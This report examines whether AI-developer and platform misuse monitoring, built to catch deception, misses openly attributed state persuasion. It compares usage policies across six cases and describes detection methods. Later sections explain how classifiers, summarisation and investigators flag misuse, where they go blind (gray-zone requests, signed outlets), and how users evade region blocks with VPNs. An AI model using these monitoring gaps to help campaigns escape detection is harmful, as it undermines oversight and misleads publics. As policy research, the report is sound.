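# Does AI misuse monitoring miss openly attributed state persuasion?

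## Open and hidden state persuasion, and the claim to be tested

State persuasion is messaging by a government, or on its behalf, that aims to shape what the public thinks. Some of it is openly attributed, meaning that it appears under the state's own name or that of an outlet known to belong to it. Examples are an ambassador's post on X and the evening news on a state broadcaster. A covert influence operation is a campaign to sway opinion that hides who is behind it, such as a network of invented people who pose as ordinary citizens and repeat a government's line.

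Social media platforms, and more recently AI developers, police political influence campaigns on their services. They mostly look for deception, such as fake accounts, false identities or hidden coordination. A government that uses these services under its own name, perhaps with AI-generated videos or articles, may leave them no deception to find. This report tests the claim that such monitoring therefore misses openly attributed state persuasion.

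### White, grey and black propaganda

Propagandists sorted their work by its source long before social media. *A Syllabus of Psychological Warfare* (Linebarger, 1946), a course text for the US War Department, used "white" for propaganda that plainly comes from a known source and "black" for propaganda whose sender conceals or falsifies the source. One of the text's illustrations is an American leaflet from the First World War that copied the German army's field postcard. A German prisoner could hand it to an American officer, who would send it to the man's family to let them know that he was well and eating beef and white bread. Although the leaflet borrowed a German format, Linebarger did not count it as black, because the Americans hid neither their authorship nor their purpose.

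Grey propaganda lies between the two, and writers disagree about what puts it there. American Foreign Relations' *Types of propaganda*, a reference article, classifies propaganda by how far the sponsor admits its part. On this account, grey material carries no attribution because the audience would be less willing to accept an official statement. O'Donnell and Jowett (2018), in *What Is Propaganda*, a textbook chapter, also consider accuracy. For them, white propaganda names its source correctly and is mostly true, while black propaganda conceals or falsifies its source and spreads lies. Grey propaganda may or may not identify its source correctly, and its accuracy is uncertain.

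The two schemes classify the Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, differently. American Foreign Relations lists it as white. O'Donnell and Jowett say that it moved into the grey in 1961, when it falsely denied any American part in the CIA-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, although its listeners knew whose station it was.

"Openly attributed" describes only a message's source, so an openly attributed message can be false and a covert one can be true. The distinction matters when judging a monitoring system, because a rule against fake accounts covers an invented person's posts even when they are accurate, but doesn't cover lies that an embassy posts under its own name.

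### Four kinds of channel and two ways to join them

*Full-Spectrum Propaganda in the Social Media Era* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2025) combines the old division between overt and covert propaganda with a newer one between broadcast and social media, giving four categories. The examples below are historical and current.

| | Broadcast | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | CGTN, the international arm of China's state television | A diplomat's account on X |
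| Covert | The "New British Broadcasting Station", a German radio station of 1940 that posed as the work of discontented Britons | A network of fake personas |

Renée DiResta and Josh Goldstein, researchers at Georgetown University, argue that states with enough resources now build all four cells and use them together instead of choosing one. In what they call a parallel campaign, the channels operate at the same time but independently. In an integrated campaign, the channels cite each other directly.

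Two tactics depend on this combination. The first is inauthentic amplification, in which covert social accounts boost material from overt state outlets to make a position seem to have more support than it does. American contractors appear to have done this. In August 2022, the Stanford Internet Observatory and the network analysis firm Graphika described well over a hundred accounts, linked to the Pentagon, that Twitter and Meta had removed. DiResta, who worked on that study, recalls in *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026) that some of the fake personas shared links to websites that disclosed in their footers that US Central Command sponsored them.

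In the reverse case, deceptive sourcing, a state outlet quotes people or publications that the state itself created as if they were independent. In McCourt School's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained*, an interview with the two researchers, DiResta gives the example of Russian state-linked media that embedded, as evidence, posts by journalists whom Russian troll factories had made up. This is a form of attribution laundering, in which a state hides the origin of its message by passing it through apparently independent voices. O'Donnell and Jowett describe an earlier case, in which British intelligence officers in New York wanted to draw the United States into the Second World War. The officers used a radio station that would broadcast only what had already appeared in the American press, so they placed their stories in friendly newspapers and then quoted the newspapers on air.

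Both tactics involve fake accounts or made-up journalists that a search for deception can catch. But a platform that removes them takes out only the covert part of the campaign, and the broadcaster keeps broadcasting. In a parallel campaign, the overt channels may have no fake accounts attached to them.

Some campaigns fit neither row of the grid well. DiResta found that after the 2022 exposure, websites linked to the Pentagon seem to have replaced fake promoters with paid advertising. She confirmed seven such sites. The two that a journalist first identified disclosed funding from the United States government but didn't mention the military, and their social media profiles didn't disclose the funding at all. Posts by the sites' main accounts on X drew more than 67 million views. Entorno Diario, an outlet aimed at Latin America, accounted for over 56 million of these with 227 posts, while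 its English-language counterpart, with similar content, got 2,426 views from 135 posts. X has no full public archive of advertisements, so DiResta infers paid promotion there from patterns like this one. Google's advertising archive directly shows that a Pentagon contractor ran advertisements for all seven sites.

The accounts that reacted to these posts appear to have belonged to real people, and the articles were mostly accurate. DiResta checked 42 that Entorno Diario had promoted and found one major factual error, though the choice of stories was relentlessly hostile to China and the headlines often overstated the facts. Across the whole network, she found only one user who correctly named the American government as the funder. A source can therefore be on record and still be unknown to nearly everyone who sees the message, which does not fit well into a two-way split between open and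 hidden.

### Actors, behaviour and content

If monitors look for deception, that is partly because of a framework that took hold around 2019. In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at Graphika, separated three things that can make a campaign objectionable: who runs it, how they spread it and what it says. Her framework, usually called ABC, has informed how many of the largest technology companies handle disinformation, according to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*. It is also a convenient way to sort rules. An actor-based rule depends on who is speaking, a behaviour-based rule on how something spreads, and a content-based rule on what it says.

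François observed that technology companies' definitions of disinformation differed a good deal but had deceptive behaviour in common. She meant techniques, such as automated accounts or paid engagement, that make a few people look like many. Facebook relied mainly on its policy against coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), its term for organised campaigns in which fake accounts or false identities are central. When it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting on behaviour rather than content, although some of the posts contained hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians.

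Rules about behaviour had practical advantages over rules about content or actors. Rules about content run into free expression. François noted that governments struggle to define harmful content and that human rights law protects much of what they would like removed. Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reports that the international working group for which she wrote the paper advised policy makers to concentrate on bad actors and deceptive behaviour and avoid decisions based on content. Rules about actors require someone to establish who the actor is, which took years for some Russian accounts. Behaviour leaves traces that a company can see in its own data, and the methods for finding them resemble those for catching spam. It seems fair to infer from the Philippine case that acting on behaviour also appealed to companies because they could say they took no side in the argument.

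François's ABC framework defines manipulative actors, the A, as people who knowingly run covert, deceptive campaigns. An embassy that posts under its own name is therefore not a manipulative actor. Its posts count as deceptive behavior, the B, only if it uses bots or similar methods, and as harmful content, the C, only if the message itself is harmful. François set out to describe viral deception, and her framework fits openly attributed persuasion poorly.

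François did record one early rule of a different type. In August 2019, after reports that Chinese state-controlled media had paid to promote posts critical of the Hong Kong protesters, Twitter stopped selling advertising to state-controlled media. The outlets could keep their ordinary accounts. François expected Twitter to have trouble distinguishing state-controlled media from independent public broadcasters that taxpayers also fund. Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed adding distribution to the three letters, and the kind of paid reach DiResta describes is more a matter of distribution than of fakery.

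### The claim in five links

Monitoring can "miss" open persuasion in the sense that monitors fail to notice it, or that they notice it but have no rule against it. An embassy's account on X is easy to find, so any difficulty for platforms lies mostly in the rules. AI developers, by contrast, see a user ask for an article or a video but often cannot see under whose name it later appears. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, mentions a former editor-in-chief of the Moldovan branch of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, who used Anthropic's AI model Claude to produce articles. From the request alone, a developer might not be able to tell whether such an article was for a state outlet or for a site that posed as independent.

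The claim as a whole holds only if five separate statements are true, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The rules reach only concealment. The policies of platforms and AI developers are public, so the first thing to do is read them, and the companies' reports of accounts they have removed or banned then show how they apply those policies. Twitter's advertising ban shows that a rule can reach an openly attributed speaker. What matters is how common such rules are and whether they still apply.

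2. Detectors look for the traces of concealment. The evidence here comes from tests of detection methods, including misuse classifiers, which are programs that flag prompts, outputs or accounts likely to break an AI developer's rules. A detector learns from examples, so the choice of examples matters. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025), a study of state campaigns on Twitter, uses data on 26 campaigns from 16 countries. The state-backed accounts in the data are ones that the platform suspended for manipulation, which it defined by such things as multiple accounts, fake accounts and automation. The comparison group consists of ordinary users who discussed the same topics at the same time. For Iran that gives 5,902 suspended accounts against 37,232 others. An Iranian embassy account that had broken no rule would not be among the 5,902, and a program trained on this data would have no example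 of it to learn from as a state campaign.

3. States do persuade openly, and on a scale worth caring about. Measurements of live campaigns bear on this, among them the posts of Iran's embassies during the 2026 war, and so do records of what states pay to media and influencers. China's spending is an older example. DiResta, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Telling China's Story*, reported that CGTN broadcast in seven languages, that China Radio International had contracts with more than a dozen American radio stations, and that the state newspaper China Daily paid as much as $250,000 an issue for inserts in papers such as the Washington Post. War on the Rocks' *China's Global Public Opinion War with the United States and the West* complains that analysts fix on Beijing's covert operations and study them apart from its much more visible efforts. Influencers are an awkward case, since a real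 person with a real account may be taking a government's money without telling the audience. The account is authentic and the sponsorship is undisclosed.

4. Open persuasion reaches people and moves them. These are two findings, and the first does not establish the second. On reach, CyberScoop reports that the Pentagon's own overt social media posts drew orders of magnitude more engagement than the covert network exposed in 2022. Yet an audience can listen without being persuaded. In the winter of 1939–40 French soldiers tuned in to Paul Ferdonnet, a Frenchman broadcasting for the Germans from Stuttgart while claiming to be a patriot. According to O'Donnell and Jowett they found him more entertaining than their own official radio, and had no thought of deserting. Claims of success need the same care. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which American forces dropped 29 million leaflets on Iraqi troops,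 three quarters of Iraqi defectors said that the leaflets and radio broadcasts had influenced them. That figure comes only from men who did defect, and cannot show how many others read a leaflet and stayed where they were. Experiments are better evidence, particularly those in which some people learn who is behind a message and others do not.

5. Open persuasion ought to count as misuse. No measurement can settle this one. It turns on law, on free expression and on what people think governments may properly do. Persuading foreigners in public is a large part of an embassy's job. During the Cold War listeners in the Soviet bloc valued the Voice of America as a source of news, while their governments regarded it as manipulation, and a rule against state persuasion as such would have applied to it as much as to Radio Moscow. On the other side, a small-print notice that hardly anyone reads may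 leave an audience little better informed than no notice would, and a state can mislead by its choice of true stories. Existing law offers some guidance, since it sometimes sets duties according to who speaks or who pays. If open persuasion is legitimate, though, the other four statements could all be true and a company that left embassies alone would still be doing nothing wrong.

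## What platforms and AI developers forbid

If monitors can act only against concealment, companies' published rules should show it. A platform's rules apply to anyone who posts there, whatever tools they used, while an AI developer's rules apply to anyone who uses its model, wherever the output ends up. An embassy that makes a video with one company's model and posts it on another company's platform has to follow both sets of rules.

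### Meta's reasons for judging behaviour

In 2019 Nathaniel Gleicher, then Meta's head of cybersecurity policy, explained a revision of the company's policy in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*. Meta had taken down more than 50 networks for coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) in the previous year. Gleicher wrote that most of what such networks shared was not provably false, and would have been acceptable political speech if real audiences had shared it. He objected that the operators hid who they were, faked their popularity or dodged earlier penalties. The company therefore acted on that conduct, regardless of the message or the speaker.

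Gleicher did not discuss open persuasion, but his reasoning carries over to it. If Facebook would accept a message from a crowd of real people, it has little reason to forbid an embassy from posting the same message under its own name, unless it objects to governments as such. Gleicher did treat a government's involvement as making deception worse. He considered two kinds of CIB particularly egregious: foreign-led efforts to manipulate another country's public debate, and operations that a government runs against its own citizens. In those cases the company would remove everything on the platform connected to the operation and to the people and organisations behind it, whereas in an ordinary domestic case it would remove the accounts, pages and groups directly involved.

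Speakers thus broke this policy only if they used deception, but their identity could then raise the penalty. A ministry caught running fake accounts could lose its official page as well. The policy did not penalise ministries that used only their official pages.

### How Meta's wording has changed

Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, applies only to networks of inauthentic "assets" (accounts, pages or groups) that the same people control and use to deceive Meta or its users, or to escape enforcement. Coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) is the sophisticated form, in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or look authentic. Foreign interference is CIB whose operators are in a different country from their audience.

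Meta's definition of "foreign interference" requires false identities, so it excludes an ambassador who tells the host country's voters whom to reject, although the everyday meaning of the term would include this. The definition also depends on where the operators are. If embassy staff ran fake personas from inside the host country, that would be CIB but, on a literal reading, not foreign interference.

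Meta's descriptions of CIB refer sometimes to "fake accounts" and sometimes to "false identities" because the company has rewritten the policy several times. Its change log preserves the older wordings without dates. An early version required several accounts or pages working together, with fake accounts central to the operation. A later one referred to inauthentic accounts and added that the operators must pursue strategic objectives and mainly seek to manipulate public debate. The current version, of which Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* is a clean copy, uses the term "false identities" and drops the conditions about objectives and public debate. The offence is now wider because the campaign need not be about politics, and because someone can presumably use a false identity on a hijacked or bought account that a real person opened.

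Other edits narrowed the policy, and one of them matters for influencers. The early versions defined inauthentic behaviour as using *any* Facebook or Instagram account, page or group to mislead people about, among other things, the source of content and the identity, purpose or origin of the entity behind it. A real blogger who hid a ministry's payment would fit that description fairly well. The current version requires the accounts to be inauthentic, and it still mentions identity and origin but not purpose. The same blogger fits this version badly, since her account isn't fake. Meta could still argue that an account is inauthentic if its owner hides whom she speaks for, but the definition doesn't clearly settle the point.

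Meta also removed a ban on misleading people about how popular something is. That ban would have covered an open state outlet that used a network of fake accounts to make its posts look popular. Some of this conduct may still count as deception about the "origin of an audience", and Meta has separate rules on spam. Meta also deleted "government interference", its name for CIB attributable to a government. This deletion doesn't allow any campaign that was banned before, because all government interference was already CIB.

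### Official accounts and groups of real people

One clause in Meta's policy does apply to governments that speak under their own names. It bars governments that have imposed sustained blocks on social media from denying, through their ministries, agencies or embassies, that anyone used force or that violent events took place. The ban applies only in the context of an attack on another state's territorial integrity that violates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter, which bans the use of force between states.

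The clause seems written with Russia's invasion of Ukraine in mind, since Russia blocked Facebook soon after the invasion began in 2022. It combines an actor-based test with a content-based one and doesn't require concealment, so Meta's rules also cover some open speakers. But it is very narrow. An embassy may justify an invasion, as long as it doesn't deny that one took place. An Iranian embassy meets the actor-based test because Iran also blocks Facebook, but the clause doesn't cover a cartoon that mocks an enemy's president, because the cartoon makes no such denial.

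Real people acting together can break Meta's rules as well. In September 2021 Facebook, now Meta, announced a policy against "coordinated social harm" by networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules or cause harm off the platform. It first applied the policy to accounts and pages linked to Querdenken, a German movement against pandemic restrictions. The policy does not require false identities, so it could in principle cover a group of real influencers working for a state. But they would have to systematically break another rule, such as those on incitement or hate speech, and influencers who repeat a ministry's slanted account of a war are not doing that.

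The other large platforms have similar rules against deceptive networks. Twitter, now X, suspended the state-backed accounts examined in *Beyond Interaction Patterns* under such a rule. YouTube, which Google owns, describes its removals of such networks as action against "coordinated influence operations".

### Labels for state media

Where platforms have dealt with open state outlets, they have mostly labelled them. A label is an actor-based measure that tells users whose outlet they are looking at but forbids nothing. In 2018, YouTube began putting notices on videos from broadcasters that receive government or public money. Facebook and Twitter introduced labels in 2020, based on editorial control instead of funding. The difference matters because a funding test puts a notice on the BBC as well as on RT, Russia's international state broadcaster.

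Sato's *TikTok is expanding its state-controlled media label to more countries* reports that TikTok did not pilot its labels until 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and then extended them to more markets. In 2024 TikTok went further and announced that it would restrict the reach of state-affiliated media accounts that address international audiences about global events and affairs, according to the technology news site techyes. Of the platform rules covered here, this comes closest to a rule against open state persuasion, because it depends on who is speaking and to whom, and applies even to outlets that are honest and accurate. However, it leaves out embassies, because TikTok (2024) treats the accounts of governments, politicians and parties as a separate category from media.

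X, by contrast, no longer labels state media. In April 2023, some months after Elon Musk bought the company, it applied its "state-affiliated media" label to National Public Radio, an American broadcaster that gets a small part of its income from public funds. François had foreseen this kind of confusion in 2019. NPR stopped posting, and X soon removed such labels from all accounts, including those of Russian and Chinese state outlets, so readers have since had no label to tell them that CGTN belongs to the Chinese state.

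Labels attach to outlets, so they don't carry over when someone else repeats the message. If a viewer downloads a state broadcaster's clip and reposts it, the copy is an ordinary user's post and has no label. Researchers have tested in experiments how much labels change what audiences believe.

Another type of label concerns how a video was made. TikTok has required users to label AI-generated or edited media that show realistic-looking scenes or people. ConductAtlas' *Coordinated inauthentic behavior and influence operations prohibition*, a machine-written summary of the guidelines that took effect in September 2026, lists the same requirement and another to use TikTok's disclosure setting for content that promotes a product, brand or business. State persuasion can fall outside both. An AI-generated cartoon needs no AI label because it is not realistic. A ministry's view of a border dispute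 is not obviously a product, brand or business, although TikTok separately bans paid political advertising and has extended that ban to creators paid for political content.

### What AI developers count as deception

Anthropic has the most explicit rules on influence campaigns among the AI developers compared here. Its current policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and has a new section on deceptive campaigns. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) explains that the company added the section because it had seen state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. Anthropic already forbade this, but the prohibitions were spread across its rules on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation.

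The new section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids users from creating fake personas, media outlets or organisations to mislead people about where a message comes from or how many people agree with it. It also forbids attribution laundering, in which content is spread through apparently independent outlets to hide a common source, and building or selling tools for such campaigns. Users also may not seed the sources that search engines and AI systems draw on with material that misrepresents its origin, authorship or independence. A state outlet that publishes thousands of articles under its own name, hoping that chatbots will repeat them, does not misrepresent any of these.

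The section also forbids users to misrepresent or intentionally conceal who sponsors a message meant to influence public opinion or officials. This goes beyond Meta's rule because it applies to a real person with a real account. The policy doesn't specify how visible a disclosure has to be. The two Pentagon-linked sites disclosed government funding but didn't mention the military, and whether that counts as intentional concealment depends on how Anthropic interprets the rule.

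OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has no clause on sponsorship. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026, contain general bans on using its services for manipulation, deceit or impersonation. OpenAI's influence operations team uses a more specific concept. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to shape opinion or politics that do not reveal the true identity "or intentions" of those behind them. Taken literally, "or intentions" might cover an embassy, since diplomats rarely explain why they are saying something. But the definition also requires deception, and the reported case was a covert one in which accounts originating in Russia promoted a self-described expert community based in Israel.

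Google's rules are shorter and older. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) lists five kinds of misleading activity. Four are banned only when the user acts "in order to deceive". These four include impersonating someone without disclosure, making misleading claims about governmental or democratic processes, and passing off generated content as purely human work. The fifth category covers frauds, scams and other deceptive actions in general. The policy has no rule on sponsorship, campaigns or fake outlets, though a network of fake personas would probably count as a deceptive action. Google's help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives examples of the misuse that its systems and reviewers look for, such as fraud and attempts to get round safety protections, but does not mention influence operations. Google may make exceptions for artistic or educational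 reasons, or where the public benefit is substantial.

### Developer rules that reach an open speaker

Developers have also had rules that apply to openly attributed speech. Anthropic once forbade users to promote or advocate for any particular political "candidate, party, issue or position". That rule would have covered an embassy defending its government's position under its own name, as well as a resident who wanted help with a letter about a new bypass.

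Anthropic dropped this blanket ban in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains that the ban had got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing. The replacement was aimed at uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target voters. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the 2025 and 2026 texts and found that the 2026 revision removed the ban on personalised vote or campaign targeting. It also took automatically generated content for publication off the list of high-risk uses, where it had required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. A state newsroom in a permitted country can therefore publish Claude's articles under its own brand with fewer conditions than it could a year earlier. At Anthropic, at least, the rules on political speech have moved towards deception as the main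 test, largely in line with the claim.

OpenAI still restricts political campaigning, with no exception for senders who identify themselves. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as generating or distributing "scaled" messages that advocate, directly or by implication, for or against a candidate, a party or a ballot measure. The rule applies to all users, whether or not they belong to an official campaign. It prohibits individualised campaign messages even if a person checks each one before it goes out. A campaign may still ask ChatGPT to help with a speech, a script or talking points that a person will deliver. OpenAI says it limits campaign uses to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI.

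This rule is the clearest evidence that AI developers forbid more than concealment, but it concerns elections. A government that wants foreigners to think well of its war, trade policy or human rights record usually does not need to mention a candidate. OpenAI also bans "lobbying", without further detail, and that ban might cover a state's messages to another country's legislators. It bans election interference and demobilisation (discouraging people from voting) too, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* states that these bans apply to cartoon imagery. The policy's latest revision did not change the campaign rules. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists changes on other subjects, such as training rival models and national security work.

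A second type of rule depends on whether the content is true. Anthropic forbids users to create or spread deceptive or misleading information about groups, entities, people or events, and has a similar ban for political and electoral contexts. Neither ban depends on who publishes the content, so an embassy that used Claude to write a false account of an air strike would break the policy even if it published the account under its own name. Google's ban on misleading claims covers a narrower range of subjects, and applies more clearly to a false statement about how to vote than to one about an air strike. OpenAI relies on its general ban on deceiving people.

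Rules against falsehood can easily miss this kind of persuasion. The Pentagon-linked site whose articles DiResta checked was mostly accurate, and its slant came from which stories it chose to run. That selection might count as "misleading" in Anthropic's sense, but a reviewer would have to see the whole run of articles to notice it, not just a request for one accurate article.

Rijo points out that Anthropic used to penalize only violations it had learned of, but may now act when it suspects one. The milder responses now include a warning. For a developer that can't see where an article will appear or under whose name, being able to act on suspicion may matter more in practice than any of the definitions.

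Both companies can also relax their rules for governments they approve of. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's public mission and legal authority if it judges the safeguards adequate. The clause does not list any restriction that such a contract must keep. OpenAI requires prior approval for any national security or intelligence use of its services, and it may grant individual partners exceptions to other rules. An army's information campaign would presumably need that approval even if the army signed every post, while a tourism ministry's campaign would not.

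### Limits by region

Developers' bluntest actor-based rules concern geography. RTÉ reported in 2025 that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, among other countries, could not use Anthropic's commercial services. Some got round this through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to organisations that such jurisdictions control through ownership, wherever they operate, including any entity more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. Anthropic said it was worried that authoritarian governments can compel these companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products are also unavailable in China (Free Malaysia Today, *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*, 2025).

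This rule prohibits a good deal of persuasion, although it isn't about persuasion. A Chinese state broadcaster may not use Claude even to write an accurate, branded weather report. The rule also prohibits unrelated uses, such as work on a Chinese firm's accounting software, and it doesn't cover the government of any country Anthropic serves. An American or British state-funded outlet can use Claude for the same weather report without breaking any rule.

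Region limits also make it harder to tell whether a developer would object to open state persuasion in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes four banned accounts whose users drafted material for Russian state media. One belonged to an employee of a state-owned outlet who wrote captions, headlines and voiceover scripts for live broadcasts. Viewers of such a broadcast know whose channel they are watching. Describing the cases as a group, Anthropic stressed that the users had tried to hide their identities and that some of the stories had passed through chains of outlets that made them look independently confirmed. It did not say which clause each user had broken. Even if the employee had asked for captions under a real name from an office in Moscow, the region limit would have been enough to end the account.

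Some people in excluded countries still gain access. The same report describes three Iranian accounts whose users relied on foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Evading the block is itself a breach of the Usage Policy. The rule is less clear about clients in excluded countries. If a ministry in one of them pays a writer in Nairobi who uses Claude there, the writer is an individual in a permitted place, and nobody has given the ministry access to the model. One of the four accounts in the Russian cases belonged to a contractor, described only as having links to Russia, who wrote for Sputnik's Spanish service.

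### Six cases

The table below applies these texts to six cases. The Meta column covers only the inauthentic behaviour policy. The other columns assume that the person named in the row used that developer's model to make the material. Unless marked otherwise, the content is true or plainly fictional and the user is in a permitted country. "F" marks a verdict that could become a breach if the content made a false claim, and "R" marks one that would become a breach if the user were in an excluded region.

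| Case | Meta | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A ministry runs a network of fake accounts | Breach | Breach | Breach | Probable breach |
| An embassy posts AI satire under its own name | No breach (F, only for denials of force) | No breach (F, R) | No breach outside elections (F, R) | No breach (F) |
| A state broadcaster drafts a true script for its own channel | No breach | No breach (F, R) | No breach (F, R) | No breach (F) |
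| An influencer takes a ministry's money and says so | No breach | No breach (F, R) | No breach outside elections (F, R) | No breach (F) |
| An influencer takes the money and hides it | Probably no breach | Breach | Probable breach | Unclear |
| An influencer reposts a ministry's video unpaid | No breach | No breach (F, R) | No breach (F, R) | No breach (F) |

Satire is harder to classify than the table suggests. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction", but only from its ban on impersonation and fake personas. Its separate ban on misleading information about people and events has no such exemption. A cartoon in which a president is a plastic toy would hardly mislead anyone. A realistic video of the same president announcing a surrender could, and Anthropic forbids content that falsely appears to come from a real official, including synthetic media not disclosed as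 synthetic. OpenAI restricts the use of a person's likeness without consent where viewers might take it for real. Signing the post doesn't help the embassy under either rule, because the deception is about who appears in the video. Anthropic also has a broad rule against humiliating individuals, which a strict reader could apply to a good deal of political cartooning.

A platform may also act when its deception rule seems to provide little basis for doing so. In 2026, YouTube removed the channel of Explosive Media, a maker of Lego-style videos that took Iran's side in the war.

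An election can change which rules apply to the embassy and to the influencer who discloses payment. If the embassy used ChatGPT to produce hundreds of variants of the satire, attacking a party in the host country a month before a vote, OpenAI's ban on scaled campaign messaging would apply, even though every post is signed and none contains a false statement. The same campaign would break no obvious rule in Anthropic's present policy if the embassy belonged to a supported country. Meta's inauthentic behaviour policy would not apply either, because the account is what it appears to be.

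The companies' rules differ most on influencers who hide payment. Anthropic's wording fits this case exactly. Meta's early wording did too, but its current wording probably doesn't. Anthropic is badly placed to enforce its rule, though, because it may see a request for a two-minute script about a country's beaches or army but can't see the payment. The platform can see the post and the account's history, but it usually can't see the payment either.

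The rules restrict the unpaid reposter least. She has nothing to disclose, and reposting someone else's video doesn't require an AI model, so the developers' policies may not apply to her. The "F" in her row matters only if she uses a model to write false commentary of her own. She is also the most convenient of the three influencers for the state. Her copy of the video carries no state-media label, and if the ministry made the video in a permitted country and signed the original, nobody has broken a rule.

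## How misuse is detected, and how the methods perform in tests

AI developers see the requests sent to their models and the text the models return, while platforms see accounts, posts and the connections between them. The two groups have therefore built different detection methods, which researchers test in different ways.

### How an AI developer finds misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a short page about the team that investigates misuse of Claude, lists the team's steps in order. The team first detects worrying activity, and every later step depends on what it detects. It then investigates the activity, works out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and bans the accounts. Finally, it uses what it learned to improve the safeguards and shares its findings where relevant.

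Automatic classifiers do much of the early sorting. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes them as versions of Claude that the company has prompted or trained to recognise specific types of violation. Several run at once during a conversation. If one flags a likely attempt to produce spam, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. A pattern of violations can lead to a warning or a ban. Because the classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read), they must use little computing power and rarely disturb harmless users.

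A classifier that reads one conversation at a time recognises only the harms it was trained on. It also misses harms that appear only in aggregate, such as a click farm whose individual requests look innocent. To address this, Anthropic describes a method on its Alignment Science Blog called hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries, so that the system can reason across many conversations. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of what the method can reveal. The method also corrects false alarms. In its account of safeguards against nuclear misuse, Anthropic reports that a classifier flagged harmless discussions of current events, and that reviewing several flagged conversations together cleared them.

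A separate tool groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can see what people use Claude for while preserving their privacy. Investigators also compare an account's activity with normal use, looking for signs such as sudden spikes, and check their findings against industry reports and other outside data. Some cases start with a tip. One of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came to light through All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group. Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for several others, but doesn't say what the first signal was.

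According to that report, Anthropic trains its systems to detect the signals produced by planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing the material, and each investigation supplies new signals. But the company defines influence operations as efforts to deceive, distort or covertly influence, "typically while concealing the activity's origin, sponsorship, or coordination". If most of the cases it investigates involve concealment, the detectors will have the same bias towards hidden campaigns as the Twitter data behind *Beyond Interaction Patterns*.

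Even so, Anthropic's internal detections found the four accounts that supplied Russian state media. The company doesn't say whether the text, the users' attempts to hide their identities or a breach of the region limits triggered the detections. A newsroom that hid nothing and worked from a permitted country could be detected only from the text.

Human investigators can examine only a small part of what the automatic systems flag. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and the company reversed 1,700 bans. The report does not break down the bans by type of misuse, so outsiders can't tell how many involved influence operations. The reversals are a poor guide to the error rate because most banned users never appealed and the company judges the appeals itself.

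### The gray zone

Many requests that serve a harmful campaign are harmless in themselves. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that "a meaningful share of threat activity" falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on context. Its examples are translating text, modifying code and creating a website. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns in how the people behind an account behave instead of judging single requests.

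One of its cases shows how context can help determine whether a request is misuse. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT to draft short, polite emails written as if from an academic or a conference organiser. Many real academics could have made the same request. But in at least one case, the email address used to register the ChatGPT account had reportedly also sent phishing messages, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

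A state newsroom's requests fall in the gray zone. An editor might ask for a Spanish translation of a ministry statement, a shorter version of a wire report, five headlines and some code for the outlet's website, and a commercial news agency asks for the same things. The account's wider pattern doesn't help much either, because any news desk works steadily during office hours, on a few subjects and in a fixed house style. Tracing the phishing emails would uncover a fraud, whereas an investigator who traced the newsroom's articles would find them on a state outlet's website, under its own name. This use breaks a rule only if the region limit applies or the content is false or otherwise forbidden.

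Outsiders can sometimes infer from published text that AI wrote it, and which model was used. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined articles from Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that publishes largely through a network of news-style websites called CopyCop. The articles contained leaked prompts and repetitive text, which pointed to AI generation, and a comparison of seven models suggested that the operators had most likely used Meta's Llama 3 family. Anyone can download those models and run them privately, so that no developer sees the requests. But the study began with a campaign that others had already exposed. The same method applied to an openly attributed outlet would show that the outlet writes with AI, which is usually no offence.

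### Tests of what models will write

Published tests by AI developers and outside evaluators mostly measure whether a model refuses a request, not whether anyone notices the account that made it.

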